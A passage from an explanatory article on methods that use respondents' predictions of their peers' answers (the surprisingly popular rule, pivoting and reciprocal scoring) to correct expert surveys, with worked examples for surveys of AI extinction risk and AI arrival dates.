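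A single failure to beat the majority is weak evidence against the rule. When Prelec and colleagues simulated studies with 30 ideal respondents and 50 questions, the rule had a statistically significant advantage in only about 40% of the studies. Football is also partly luck, so a rule that identified the stronger team would still mispredict many games. But luck affects the majority's picks too, so it doesn't explain why the rule did no better than a coin flip when the two differed.

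### Harder questions and rival rules

The difficulty of the questions matters as well as expertise. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) asked 459 respondents to judge 100 statements each from a set of 500 true-or-false science statements. The set had five levels of difficulty and was based on worksheets for American schoolchildren. Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025) later used these answers to compare several rules in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*. The majority answer was wrong on 114 statements, and the surprisingly popular answer was wrong on 81.

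The rule helped most at the middle level, where errors fell from 29 to 15. At the easiest level, it made four errors and the majority made three. At the hardest level, it reduced errors only from 32 to 27. The rule relies on people who answer correctly knowing more about how everyone else answers, and this connection was weaker for the harder statements.

Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022), in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, identified another weakness in the rule. It does not always give better-informed people more weight, because a vote looks the same whether the voter is 51% or 99% sure. Their alternative uses probabilities instead of votes, and chooses an answer if respondents, on average, give it a higher probability than they predict others will. In theory, this version always gives more weight to people with better evidence, and it outperformed the original on a set of 500 problems.

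Zhang and colleagues proposed a rule that is easier to explain. It picks the answer, yes or no, of whichever group better predicted the average estimate of the whole crowd. On 50 questions about state capitals, it made two errors, compared with seven for the surprisingly popular rule and 24 for the majority. On the science statements, it made 79 errors and the surprisingly popular rule made 81, so the new rule's advantage may depend on questions with an obvious misleading clue.

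*The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2021, revised 2026) reports a harder test. The researchers asked 199 people in Singapore about the prices of 20 NFTs, digital artworks whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain. Participants assigned probabilities to four price ranges and predicted the average probabilities the group would assign. To apply the surprisingly popular idea, the researchers merged the ranges into two categories, cheap and expensive, and chose the one to which participants gave more probability on average than they had predicted.

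The surprisingly popular version put 10 of the 20 items in the correct half. Choosing the price range with the highest average probability also got 10 right, but it called almost everything cheap and missed all nine expensive items. The surprisingly popular version found four of those nine but called five of the 11 cheap items expensive. It corrected the same bias against high prices as in the earlier art study, but this time it added as many errors as it removed.

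Chen and colleagues also point out that the original rule's guarantee holds only when there are two possible worlds. Their own method, which handles more, uses the relationship between respondents' own probabilities and their predictions to estimate the average answer in each world, then picks the world whose estimate is closest to the actual average. When they reduced its answers to cheap or expensive, it was right for 12 of the 20 items, which was not a significant improvement.

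*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which compared ways to combine language models' answers, also found that the surprisingly popular answer was no better than the majority's.

These results support using the rule for questions with two possible answers, where a widely known clue points to the wrong one and some respondents know both the right answer and why others miss it. The rule helps little when everyone has the same information, when the facts that would settle the question don't exist yet, or when respondents have no idea how others will answer.

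### AI safety specialists as an informed minority

Suppose that organizers ask AI researchers whether the chance of human extinction from AI is at least 10%. The rule would help if AI safety specialists, like the people who know about Harrisburg, had better evidence than their colleagues and knew that most colleagues disagreed.

There is reason to think safety specialists would predict the vote better than other AI researchers. Most of the AI experts in Field's survey were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, one of the main arguments for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous. Safety specialists know such arguments and often hear the objections to them. A specialist can probably explain why a computer-vision researcher isn't worried, while the vision researcher may not know the specialist's argument. If specialists do predict the vote better, their answer could be surprisingly popular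 even if most researchers reject it.

But a mistaken group could produce the same pattern. Suppose that a minority makes up a share p of respondents. Its members predict that a share m will give their answer, and everyone else predicts q. The average prediction is:

p × m + (1 − p) × q

If the minority knows its own size, m = p, and the average prediction is below p whenever q is below p. For example, if 20% of respondents hold a view and predict 20%, while the rest predict 10%, the average prediction is 12%, so the view is surprisingly popular by eight points. If a minority knows its own size and others underestimate it, the rule will choose the minority's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

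Confident subcultures often meet this description. Their members live and work among people who disagree with them, so they know fairly well what the majority thinks. Outsiders may rarely meet a member and may underestimate how many there are. The rule would not distinguish a close-knit group that had talked itself into an exaggerated fear of AI from a group that had discovered a real danger. It would also treat a group of skeptics the same way if they were sure that the risk is negligible and knew that most of their colleagues took it more seriously. The rule proposed by Zhang and colleagues has the same problem, because it also favors whichever side predicts the crowd better.

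The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that respondents know how many people would hold each view in each possible world. If 20% of researchers would be alarmed whether or not AI was dangerous, ideal respondents would know this and predict 20%, so the alarmed answer would not be surprisingly popular, but real researchers may have no idea how large the alarmed group is.

The disagreement is therefore about whether fewer researchers would be alarmed if AI were actually safe. This is plausible for concerns that come from experiments, because safe systems would presumably misbehave less often when tested. It is less plausible for concerns that come from general arguments about intelligent machines, because people could have found those arguments just as convincing if the arguments were wrong. The number of alarmed researchers is much evidence about whether AI is safe only in the first case.

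The specialists may also not know that they are a minority. In the XPT, the people most convinced of AI risk overestimated others' long-range forecasts. If the 20% of respondents who were alarmed expected 70% to agree with them, and the rest still predicted 10%, the average prediction would be 22%. That is more than the actual 20%, so the rule would select the majority's answer.

Mistakes about what other researchers believe can also change the result by themselves. Suppose that 40% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, but that researchers predict, on average, that 30% do. The rule selects "10% or more" because that answer is more common than predicted. If a month of alarming headlines raised the average prediction to 50% without changing anyone's own view, the rule would select the less alarming answer, "below 10%".

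Deference is also a problem because it makes votes depend on one another. Chen and colleagues assume that evidence is mostly independent, which they say would not suit political questions on which everyone relies on the same few noisy news sources. AI researchers who take their view of extinction from a few prominent colleagues are in a similar situation. The original rule's independence assumption is even stricter, so it would be sensible to ask respondents for their independent impressions instead of their all-things-considered views.

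Respondents who care about the outcome could also manipulate it. Someone who wants "yes" to win can vote "yes" and predict that hardly anyone else will. If a tenth of respondents lowered their predictions from 30% to zero, the average would fall by three points, which would have been more than enough to reverse the prediction for the Browns game. Prelec and colleagues recommend truth-serum payments to discourage such manipulation on controversial topics.

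Organizers could look for an informed minority by asking specialists and other researchers about AI developments that will be settled within a year or two. If the specialists' minority answers usually turned out to be right, organizers would have more reason to trust the rule on questions about extinction. However, people who are good at forecasting next year's models might not be good at forecasting their long-term consequences.

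### A category instead of a probability

Even if the specialists are right, "at least 10%" could mean 11% or 90%. The margin by which an answer's vote share exceeds its predicted share doesn't narrow this range. In the two models above, the correct answer exceeded its prediction by 14 points for Philadelphia and 25 points for Columbia, though both answers were equally true. The margin depends on how people would have voted in the other world, not on how probable the answer is.

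Asking about several thresholds does not reliably solve this, because the rule's conclusions can contradict one another. Suppose 60% of researchers put the risk at 5% or more, and respondents had predicted that 65% would. The rule concludes that the risk is below 5%. If 40% put it at 10% or more, and respondents had predicted that 25% would, the rule also concludes that the risk is at least 10%.

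Organizers could instead offer several ranges in a single question. More than one range may then receive more votes than predicted, and the range that exceeds its prediction by the most is not guaranteed to be correct. Prelec and colleagues therefore use a different score when there are more than two answers:

score for answer k = (votes for k) × Σᵢ [(share that k's voters predict for i) / (share that i's voters predict for k)]

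The sum covers every answer i, including k. In the Philadelphia model, "no" scores 1/3 × (1 + 5) = 2 and "yes" scores 2/3 × (1 + 0.2) = 0.8, so "no" wins again. The guarantee holds if the people who choose an answer consider it more probable than anyone else does. For AI risk, the method would still select only a range, such as 5–20%.

Asking directly whether extinction will happen would not help either. The theorem assumes that a large enough crowd has the evidence to determine which possible world is actual, so its answer could only be extinction or survival, even if the outcome depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

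McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, developed a version that does produce probabilities. It treats votes and predictions as noisy and calculates the probability that each answer is correct. For the question about the 10% threshold, it might give a 70% chance that "at least 10%" is the right category, which is different from a 70% chance of extinction.

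To turn that into an estimate of the risk, we would need a typical value for each category. If the typical value is about 30% above the threshold and 2% below it, the estimate is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 2%, or about 22%. If the higher value is 12% instead of 30%, the estimate falls to 9%. The votes and predictions about the threshold don't determine which value to use.

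## Correcting average probabilities and dates with peer predictions

The surprisingly popular rule chooses a category, but surveys of AI risk need a number, which *pivoting* produces. Each respondent gives her own estimate and predicts the others' average estimate (her meta-prediction). The organizers then move the average estimate away from the average meta-prediction. Asa Palley proposed this in a 2016 dissertation, *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, and Palley and Soll published it in 2019 in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*.

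The aim is to remove the excess weight that an average gives to shared information. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that people's estimates alone are not enough for this, because each estimate mixes shared and private evidence, and giving it more weight gives more weight to both kinds. A weighted average can still work well when most of the evidence is shared, as when everyone guessing the weight of an ox has looked at the same ox.

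### Deriving the correction

Suppose every respondent has seen the same shared evidence, which by itself supports an estimate of s. Each also has some private evidence, which by itself supports t. If she gives her private evidence a weight of w, her estimate is:

x = (1 − w)s + wt

The weight depends on how informative the two kinds of evidence are. If they are equally informative, w is one half.

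To predict the average estimate, she reasons that everyone else has also seen the shared evidence. She hasn't seen their private evidence, but she expects it to point to the true value on average, and her best guess of the true value is her own estimate. Her meta-prediction is therefore:

z = (1 − w)s + wx

In a large group, errors in private evidence cancel, so that evidence averages out to the true value, θ. Writing x̄ for the average estimate and z̄ for the average meta-prediction, we get:

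x̄ = (1 − w)s + wθ

z̄ = (1 − w)s + wx̄

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives x̄ − z̄ = w(θ − x̄), and therefore:

θ = x̄ + (x̄ − z̄)/w

The formula works because the average meta-prediction is closer to the shared evidence than the average estimate is. The gap between the two averages shows which way the shared evidence has pulled the average estimate.

Suppose AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 10% on average and predict that their peers' average will be 14%. If w is 0.5, the corrected value is 10% − 4%/0.5 = 2%. Here the shared evidence alone would support 18%, and the private evidence alone would support 2%. If w is 0.25, the corrected value is −6%, which is impossible.

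Organizers don't know w. Palley and Soll's *minimal pivoting* sets it to 1, which makes the smallest correction the formula allows and gives a corrected value of 6%. But if w were 1, respondents would have no shared evidence and the two averages would be equal. They differ by four points, so w must be less than 1, and 6% is an upper limit rather than a best guess. The lower limit is 0%, which corresponds to w = 0.4. Even if all the model's assumptions hold, the two averages only narrow the risk to between 0% and 6%.

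The correction should be larger still if some respondents have no private evidence. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) divides the gap by pw instead of w when only a share p of respondents have private evidence. If half the respondents have it and give it a weight of one half, the organizers should divide the gap by 0.25 instead of 0.5.

Rilling proposes subtracting twice the gap, which turns 10% and 14% into 2%. In the model, the ideal correction is at least as large as the gap, so subtracting twice the gap never gives an estimate further from the ideal than the simple average. Rilling proves that any larger multiple could do worse than the simple average in some large crowds. If all values of p and w are equally likely, this *neutral pivoting* has a 94% chance of being closer to the ideal correction than minimal pivoting. But that assumption reflects ignorance about the crowd, and a particular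 group of AI researchers could have unusually good private evidence.

### Probabilities close to zero

Organizers can avoid negative probabilities by making the correction in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. The table shows both versions of the correction for averages of 10% and 14%.

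| Weight on private evidence (w) | Corrected in percentage points | Corrected in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 7.0% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | −6% | 2.4% |

The log-odds version always gives a probability between 0% and 100%, but it assumes instead that people combine evidence in log-odds and that private evidence averages out to the truth on that scale. At w = 0.5, the choice of scale more than doubles the estimated risk. The table converts the two averages directly to keep the example simple. In a real survey, organizers would convert each answer before averaging and would have to decide how to handle answers of 0%, whose log-odds are negative infinity.

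Palley and Soll's model treats evidence about a probability as a sample of outcomes. This suits their main experiment, in which participants estimated how often a biased coin would land heads after seeing shared flips and, in some cases, private ones. Nobody has a sample of civilizations that built advanced AI, so it's unclear what w would measure in a survey about extinction.

The coin experiment also suggests that pivoting works less well for small probabilities. Participants' estimates and their predictions of others' estimates were both biased toward 50%, perhaps because some participants believed that coins are usually fair. Minimal pivoting helped most with coins that were close to fair, and less with coins that nearly always landed on the same side. Pivoting can't remove an error that people make themselves and also expect from their peers. If every researcher adds five percentage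 points to her estimate and assumes that others do the same, the gap between the average estimate and the average prediction stays the same. The habit of writing 5% to mean "unlikely" could cause this kind of error.

Skewed answers can also lead to a correction when none is needed. In ESPAI's 2023 round, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, because some respondents gave much higher numbers than most. Suppose respondents know exactly what their colleagues think and, when asked what a typical researcher would say, predict 5%. An organizer who compares this prediction with the mean will find a four-point gap and raise the estimate from 9% to 13%, even though the prediction was accurate.

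Organizers therefore have to ask respondents to predict the same statistic they plan to correct. The median is easier to think about than the mean, and a few extreme answers hardly affect it. But the derivation assumes that private evidence averages out to the truth, and the median of skewed evidence may be well below its mean. Pivoting with medians could then correct toward a number that is too low.

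### Pivoting and undoing deference

In the λ model, respondents move part of the way from their independent impressions to the perceived consensus. If z̄ measures that consensus, the organizers can undo the move:

average impression = x̄ + (x̄ − z̄) × λ/(1 − λ)

At λ = 0.5, this is the same as minimal pivoting, so it also turns 10% and 14% into 6%. Doubling the gap corresponds to λ = 2/3.

The two 6% figures mean different things. In the λ model, 6% is the average respondents would have given if they had ignored their peers, and it could still be wrong if they share misleading evidence. In the pivoting model, respondents don't defer to their peers, and their meta-predictions differ from their estimates only because of how they reason about evidence they haven't seen. The 6% in that model is an estimate of the risk itself.

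If researchers both defer and share evidence, organizers would have to undo the deference and then pivot. They can't do this with the usual two questions, because pivoting requires predictions of other people's independent impressions.

Minimal pivoting can also overcorrect when respondents defer only moderately. Suppose impressions average 4%, the perceived consensus is 8% and λ is 0.25, so the survey average is 5%. Minimal pivoting lowers this to 2%, doubling its distance from the average impression. It brings the survey average closer to the average impression only if λ is above 1/3. In the picture experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola, the average weights that people gave their neighbors fell on either side of that value. If AI researchers behave similarly, minimal pivoting would do about as much harm as good in correcting for deference.

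### Other methods that use the same answers

Several methods avoid choosing w. In *meta-probability weighting*, Martinie and colleagues weight each person's estimate by the distance between it and her meta-prediction. In their model, people without useful private evidence give the same number for both, while people with strong private evidence expect the average to differ from their own estimate, so the method tends to give more weight to the better informed. The method requires everyone to start from the same estimate and to know how evidence is distributed among their peers.

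When probabilities are small, the method lets pessimists gain more weight than optimists. Suppose one researcher answers 1%, another answers 40%, and both expect an average of 5%. Their answers are 4 and 35 points from the expected average, so the weighted average is 36%, compared with a simple average of 20.5%. An optimist's answer can't be more than 5 points below the expected average, but a pessimist's can be much further above it. The method also gives more weight to people who stand apart from the perceived consensus, whether they have better evidence or are cranks.

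Palley and Satopää (2023), in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, also calculate a weighted average, but they use meta-predictions to choose the weights for the whole group. In the pivoting model, if the weighted average of the meta-predictions equals the simple average of the estimates, then the same weights make the weighted average of the estimates equal the truth. Suppose half the respondents answer 5% and predict 10%, and the other half answer 15% and predict 18%. The simple averages are 10% and 14%, as before. Giving all the weight to the first half makes the average meta-prediction 10%, which matches the simple average of the estimates, so the corrected estimate is 5%.

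This example also shows how organizers might estimate w. The two halves' answers differ by ten points and their meta-predictions by eight, which implies that w is 0.8. Pivoting with that value also gives 5%. But this estimate of w is too high, and the correction too small, if people project their own views onto others too strongly. Careless answers weaken the relationship between answers and meta-predictions, which makes the correction too large. Palley and Satopää's method allows for noise in people's answers, and their software, metaggR's *Knowledge-Weighted Estimate*, can run with as few as five respondents.

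Cem Peker's *surprising overshoot* method, which Rilling compares with pivoting, selects one of the respondents' estimates. In the pivoting model, a respondent whose own estimate is above the truth predicts an average that is above the actual average, so the share of predicted averages that are too high equals the share of estimates that are too high. If 80% of respondents predict too high an average, 80% of the estimates exceed the true value, and the method chooses the estimate at the 20th percentile.

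The result is always within the range of people's answers, so it can't be negative, and organizers don't need to know w. But the method needs enough respondents with different answers to find the right percentile. If many people wrote exactly 5%, a wide range of percentiles would give the same result.

Chen and colleagues' method doesn't need w either. It picks the possible world whose expected average answer is closest to the actual average. It estimates the expected averages by regressing people's meta-predictions on their own probabilities, which works only if people hold varied views. Like the surprisingly popular rule, it selects a world or a range and doesn't give a probability.

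### Tests on coins, calories and basketball

Rilling compared most of these methods on data from 12 earlier experiments. Participants estimated the calories in pictured meals, the prices of groceries and the bias of coins, predicted the winners of college basketball games, and judged science statements at five levels of difficulty. The table shows how much each method changed the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) relative to a simple average. Negative numbers are improvements.

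| Task | Median | Minimal pivoting | Neutral pivoting | Palley and Satopää's weights | Surprising overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories | +4% | −5% | −9% | −6% | −4% |
| Grocery prices | +3% | −7% | −13% | −8% | −7% |
| Coins, everyone has private flips | +4% | −29% | −30% | −30% | −30% |
| Coins, some people have private flips | +14% | −16% | −27% | −21% | −22% |
| Coins, informed people all saw the same extra flips | +10% | −8% | −8% | −7% | −13% |
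| Basketball, round of 64 | 0% | −1% | −1% | −1% | −1% |
| Basketball, round of 16 | +4% | −2% | −3% | −3% | 0% |
| Science, easiest statements | −10% | −14% | −25% | −18% | −26% |
| Science, hardest statements | +1% | −4% | −8% | −6% | −4% |

The gains were largest when the experimenters distributed the coin flips as the model assumes. When the informed participants had all seen the same extra flips, none of the four methods was significantly better than the simple average, even by Rilling's lenient 10% standard. AI safety specialists who have read the same papers may be more like this group than like people with separate samples.

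Only the basketball questions were about events that hadn't happened yet, and the gains on them were tiny. On the 24 questions about the round of 16, none of the methods was significantly better than the simple average, and surprising overshoot was very slightly worse.

The science results probably overstate how well large corrections would work for AI risk. Each statement was either true or false, so the ideal probability was always 0% or 100%. Moving an average away from 50% usually helps on such questions, even if the reason for moving it is unsound. Rilling also replaced probabilities below 0% with 0% and those above 100% with 100%, which was the right answer for many of these statements. For extinction, replacing −6% with 0% would mean declaring extinction impossible.

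Martinie and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using a stronger baseline. They *extremized* the averages, using a fixed formula to move them toward 0% or 100%, and tested their own method on the 500 science statements in the same way. On a scale from 0 to 100, their method scored 6.2 points higher than the extremized simple average and 3.4 points higher than extremized minimal pivoting. So meta-predictions improved scores beyond what extremizing alone achieved. But on the easiest statements the method was not clearly better than the extremized average, and on the basketball games none of the methods differed significantly. They suggest that the basketball sample contained no real experts.

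Extremizing would be a poor fix for surveys of AI risk. The formula that Martinie and colleagues used would turn a 10% chance of extinction into 0.4%. They set the formula's strength to a value that an earlier study had found best for groups of underconfident expert forecasters, but nobody knows whether AI researchers are underconfident about extinction.

Rilling also used the correct answers to calculate which multiple of the gap would have worked best in each experiment. The best multiple was always above one, which supports the view that minimal pivoting is cautious, but it ranged from about 1.5 for two of the coin experiments to 7.8 for grocery prices. In the example with averages of 10% and 14%, a multiple of 1.5 gives a risk of 4%, while any multiple above 2.5 gives a negative number. The best multiple was above 2.5 in nine of the 12 experiments. We therefore can't use past experiments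 to determine how far to correct a survey about AI.

Chen and colleagues' experiment on the prices of 20 digital artworks used a harder kind of question, with four possible price ranges. Their method missed the correct range by 1.25 ranges on average, compared with 1.50 for choosing the range with the highest average probability and 1.40 for choosing the one with the highest average meta-prediction. At the 5% level, the method's advantage over using average probabilities was statistically significant in one test but not in another, and its advantage over using average meta-predictions was not significant.

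These baselines were also easy to beat. Given how the true prices were distributed, picking one of the four ranges at random would miss by 1.2 ranges on average, slightly less than Chen and colleagues' method did. The method found the exact range for five items, as random choice would on average. To reduce the effect of careless answers, the researchers used a quiz about digital artworks to estimate what each participant's knowledge implied about prices. The evidence for the method was weaker without this step.

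### Arrival dates

Pivoting dates requires more care than pivoting probabilities. Suppose researchers in 2026 expect transformative AI in 2045 on average, and predict that their peers will say 2060. Minimal pivoting gives 2030, but with w = 0.5, the formula gives 2015, which is in the past.

Organizers could avoid this by working with ratios of waiting times. The researchers' own wait is 19 years and the predicted wait is 34, so the corrected wait at w = 1 is 19 × 19/34, or about 11 years. That puts the date at 2037 instead of 2030. The choice of scale matters even more for dates than for probabilities, because some people give dates centuries away, and a few of these can dominate an ordinary average.

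Some respondents also think that transformative AI may never arrive. Anyone who gives "never" even a 1% chance has no finite average arrival year to put into the formula. Using the median year instead would work for that person, but not for someone who gives "never" a 60% chance. Dropping respondents without a finite year would make the forecast earlier by removing the most skeptical people. Asking only about the date if AI does arrive, as LEAP does, avoids infinite years but requires a separate question about the chance of arrival. Respondents would then need to predict their peers' answers to both questions.

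A better approach is to ask for probabilities over ranges of years, with "never" as a separate option. The artwork experiment can serve as a model because its highest price range had no upper limit. The invented numbers below show how this could work for arrival dates.

| | By 2035 | 2036–2050 | 2051–2100 | After 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 15% | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Average meta-prediction | 25% | 35% | 28% | 12% |
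| Corrected, w = 1 | 5% | 25% | 42% | 28% |
| Corrected, w = 0.5 | −5% | 20% | 49% | 36% |

Respondents who doubt that AI will ever arrive now count the same way as everyone else. The corrected numbers always add up to 100%, and at w = 1 they form a sensible forecast. If we spread the probability evenly within each range, the year by which arrival is 50% likely moves from about 2057 to about 2074. But at w = 0.5, the chance of arrival by 2035 becomes negative. Organizers would need to set it to zero and reduce the other numbers, or use a smaller correction.

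Asking about a series of deadlines instead can produce a different contradiction. Suppose the average chance of arrival by 2040 is 30%, with a meta-prediction of 25%, and the average chance by 2050 is 45%, with a meta-prediction of 58%. Minimal pivoting gives 35% by 2040 and 32% by 2050, so the corrected chance is lower for the later deadline even though both inputs are reasonable.

The two questions must also match in wording, so respondents should predict the average answer of people who saw exactly the same question. ESPAI's forecasts depended heavily on whether respondents gave years or probabilities, so comparing a meta-prediction about one version with answers to the other would be misleading.

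Using Chen and colleagues' method to choose among these ranges would be risky. In the artwork experiment, it misclassified all four items in the open-ended top range, placing three of them in the lowest range. For arrival dates, the equivalent error would be predicting that AI will arrive by 2035 when it will never arrive.

### When respondents misjudge their peers

Pivoting assumes that respondents' errors in predicting one another's answers average out to zero. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% risk of extinction from AI, and AI researchers answer 5% on average. But they all predict that the average will be 10%, because a few prominent researchers often warn of much higher numbers in interviews. Minimal pivoting subtracts the five-point gap from the average answer and gives a risk of zero, even though the researchers were wrong only about each other's answers.

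If respondents overestimate the average by b points for reasons unrelated to the evidence, pivoting lowers the result by b/w points. With w = 0.5, overestimating the average by two points makes the corrected extinction risk four points too low. More alarming interviews would lower the corrected risk further, even if no researcher changed her mind. If the most prominent voices were skeptics, the organizers would report too high a risk.

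The other methods are also vulnerable. Because nearly everyone would have predicted too high an average, surprising overshoot would choose one of the lowest answers in the survey. Meta-probability weighting would give the most weight to whoever was furthest from the mistaken consensus.

Chen and colleagues allow for some shared misjudgment and prove how much their method can tolerate. Suppose researchers would give "AI is seriously dangerous" an average probability of 25% if it were true and 10% if it were false, and suppose it is true. If everyone overestimates the average by five points in both cases, the method reconstructs averages of 30% and 15%. The actual average of 25% is closer to 30%, so the method gives the right answer. If everyone overestimates by ten points, the reconstructed averages are 35% and 20%. The actual average is then closer to 20%, so the method wrongly indicates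 that AI isn't seriously dangerous.

Their guarantee holds if the sizes of the average errors for the two worlds add up to less than the true difference between the worlds' averages, which is 15 points in this example. On a question where researchers would hold similar views whether or not AI was dangerous, even small misjudgments could exceed that difference. The proof also requires people's mistakes about their peers to be unrelated to their own views, so it would fail if worried researchers followed the alarming interviews more closely than their colleagues did.

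Better formulas can't solve this problem completely. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023) studies a decision-maker who sees experts' recommendations and their predictions of one another's recommendations, but doesn't know how their evidence is related. It proves that this decision-maker will sometimes do worse than one who knows this, and identifies cases where the predictions don't help at all.

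Organizers might try to correct respondents' beliefs about their peers by showing them the last survey's results. If respondents then used the published average as their meta-prediction, pivoting would only extend the trend between surveys. For example, if the average had fallen from 10% to 9%, pivoting would change it to 8%. The published average could also anchor respondents' own answers.

Organizers could more usefully check whether private evidence seems to explain the gap. In the pivoting model, a respondent who has only the shared evidence expects others to agree with her on average, so her estimate and meta-prediction should be the same. ESPAI already asks how much respondents have thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so organizers could compare the estimates and meta-predictions of those who have hardly thought about these effects. If this group also answers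 5% on average and predicts that others will answer 10%, private evidence is an unlikely explanation for the gap, and organizers shouldn't use the gap to correct the estimate.

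## Reciprocal scoring: paying forecasters to predict each other

Pivoting moves the average answer away from what respondents expect their peers to say. Reciprocal scoring does nearly the opposite by paying people to forecast what others will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions whose answers come too late or never, such as how many lives a policy would save compared with doing nothing. Organizers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into independent groups. Each person earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median, so the organizers can pay everyone as soon as both groups have finished.

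Paying forecasters based on the outcome would also distort forecasts of extinction. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* gives the example of someone who forecasts whether the firm that pays her will go bankrupt. If she can collect her fee only when the firm survives, her best strategy is to report a risk of zero, whatever she believes. Someone paid this way to forecast human extinction would have the same incentive, because they could collect only if humanity survived.

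### Agreement without effort

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method's main weakness with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a prize only if all three numbers match. If all three write the same number, nobody can gain by changing their answer, because anyone who switched would lose the prize. This holds for 0 and 100 million as well as for 500 million.

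The lazy equilibria disappear if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, because they can then win only by doing it too. This solution assumes that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number. That is reasonable for a question with a standard method of answering it, but less so for AI extinction. XPT participants could work on that question for months, and the experts' median was still 3%, compared with 0.4% for the superforecasters. Bob would have to guess which of those numbers Anna's careful work would lead her to.

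A forecaster may also expect the other group to be biased. If she thinks its members underestimate the risk of pandemics, she will earn more by lowering her forecast to match theirs. Karger and colleagues recommend recruiting only people with strong records, because the others will expect them to be right on average. Nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, so for AI risk this remedy depends on trusting that skill at short-term questions carries over to extinction risk.

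Private information is harder to deal with. A forecaster who has read an untranslated article that changes her estimate has an incentive to ignore it if she thinks the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But payment depends on the group's median, which one reader can hardly move. On average, only five of the 50 would find the article themselves, and they would have to persuade about 20 others before most of the group took it into account. An employee of an AI company who had seen confidential test results would have even less reason to use them.

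To discourage laziness, organizers can choose forecasters who value their reputations, require visible contributions to group discussions, and give prizes for written explanations that outside judges rate highly. Friends in different groups could still agree on their answers in advance, so Karger and colleagues also recommend keeping group membership anonymous or using more than two groups.

### What happens when forecasters share evidence

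Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that forecasters will be honest. They assume that a forecaster wants to be close to the truth as well as to the other forecasts:

utility = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − cost of effort

Here f is her forecast, θ is the true value and f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts. The number α measures how much she cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize. Her best forecast is a weighted average of her estimate of the truth and her estimate of what the others will say:

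f = [α × (expected truth) + π × (expected average forecast)] / (α + π)

In this model, each forecaster has only one independent piece of evidence, so her best guess of the others' average is the same as her best guess of the truth, and she reports it honestly. A larger prize makes her work harder without changing what she wants to report.

The argument fails if forecasters also share evidence. In the main example of pivoting, shared evidence alone supported an 18% risk of extinction, private evidence supported 2% on average, and respondents gave the two equal weight. Their honest answers averaged 10%, and they predicted that others would average 14%. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who expected honest answers from the other group would report her prediction, so the average report would be 14%. If she expected the other group to reason in the same way, the average would rise to 16%,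 and after one more step to 17%. It would stop rising only at 18%, where private evidence has no effect. If forecasters cared about the truth as much as the prize (α = π), the average would settle at about 12.7%, which is still further from the private evidence than the honest average of 10%.

This matches an earlier proof by Waggoner and Chen, cited by Karger and colleagues, that two people paid to match each other will report only what they both know. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* illustrates the problem with a game in which two players win if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should write just "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. The review argues that people have more reason to use private evidence when they try to match a group's median instead of a single partner's answer, since the median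 is usually more accurate. But in the example above, people trying to match the average of even a very large group still leave their private evidence out of their answers.

### Random assignment in 2021

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would be known within weeks. In early June 2021, 1,479 online participants forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. For each, they gave a central estimate and four other percentiles, such as the value they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below. The researchers excluded 195 people who failed checks, rushed through the survey or gave impossible answers.

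The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In one group, the prizes went to the participants whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes, under a proper scoring rule. In another, they went to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a superforecaster panel. In the control group, a lottery decided who won. The table shows each group's median error relative to the control group's average error, in standard deviations, so lower numbers are better.

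| Group | People | Error of central estimates | Error of all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Proper scoring rule | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

For central estimates, reciprocal scoring improved on the control group by almost as much as the proper scoring rule did. For all five percentiles, it improved on the control group by about two thirds as much, and the proper scoring rule's advantage was statistically significant.

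So people will put effort into predicting a panel, and that effort improves their forecasts. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* notes that the experiment did not have two similar groups predict each other. Participants were predicting people they probably considered better forecasters than themselves, so estimating the real outcome was a sensible way to estimate the panel's answer. According to the review, this is closer to *proxy scoring*, which compares each forecast with a crowd's combined forecast as a substitute for the truth.

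The superforecasters were also competing for prizes that depended on the outcomes, which gave the panel a reason to be accurate. No panel could have that incentive on questions about extinction, so both groups would be predicting people who were only predicting others.

### Two teams forecast COVID-19 deaths

In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues had two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters predict each other's answers. The teams estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would change those numbers. Each team worked for two weeks without communicating with the other.

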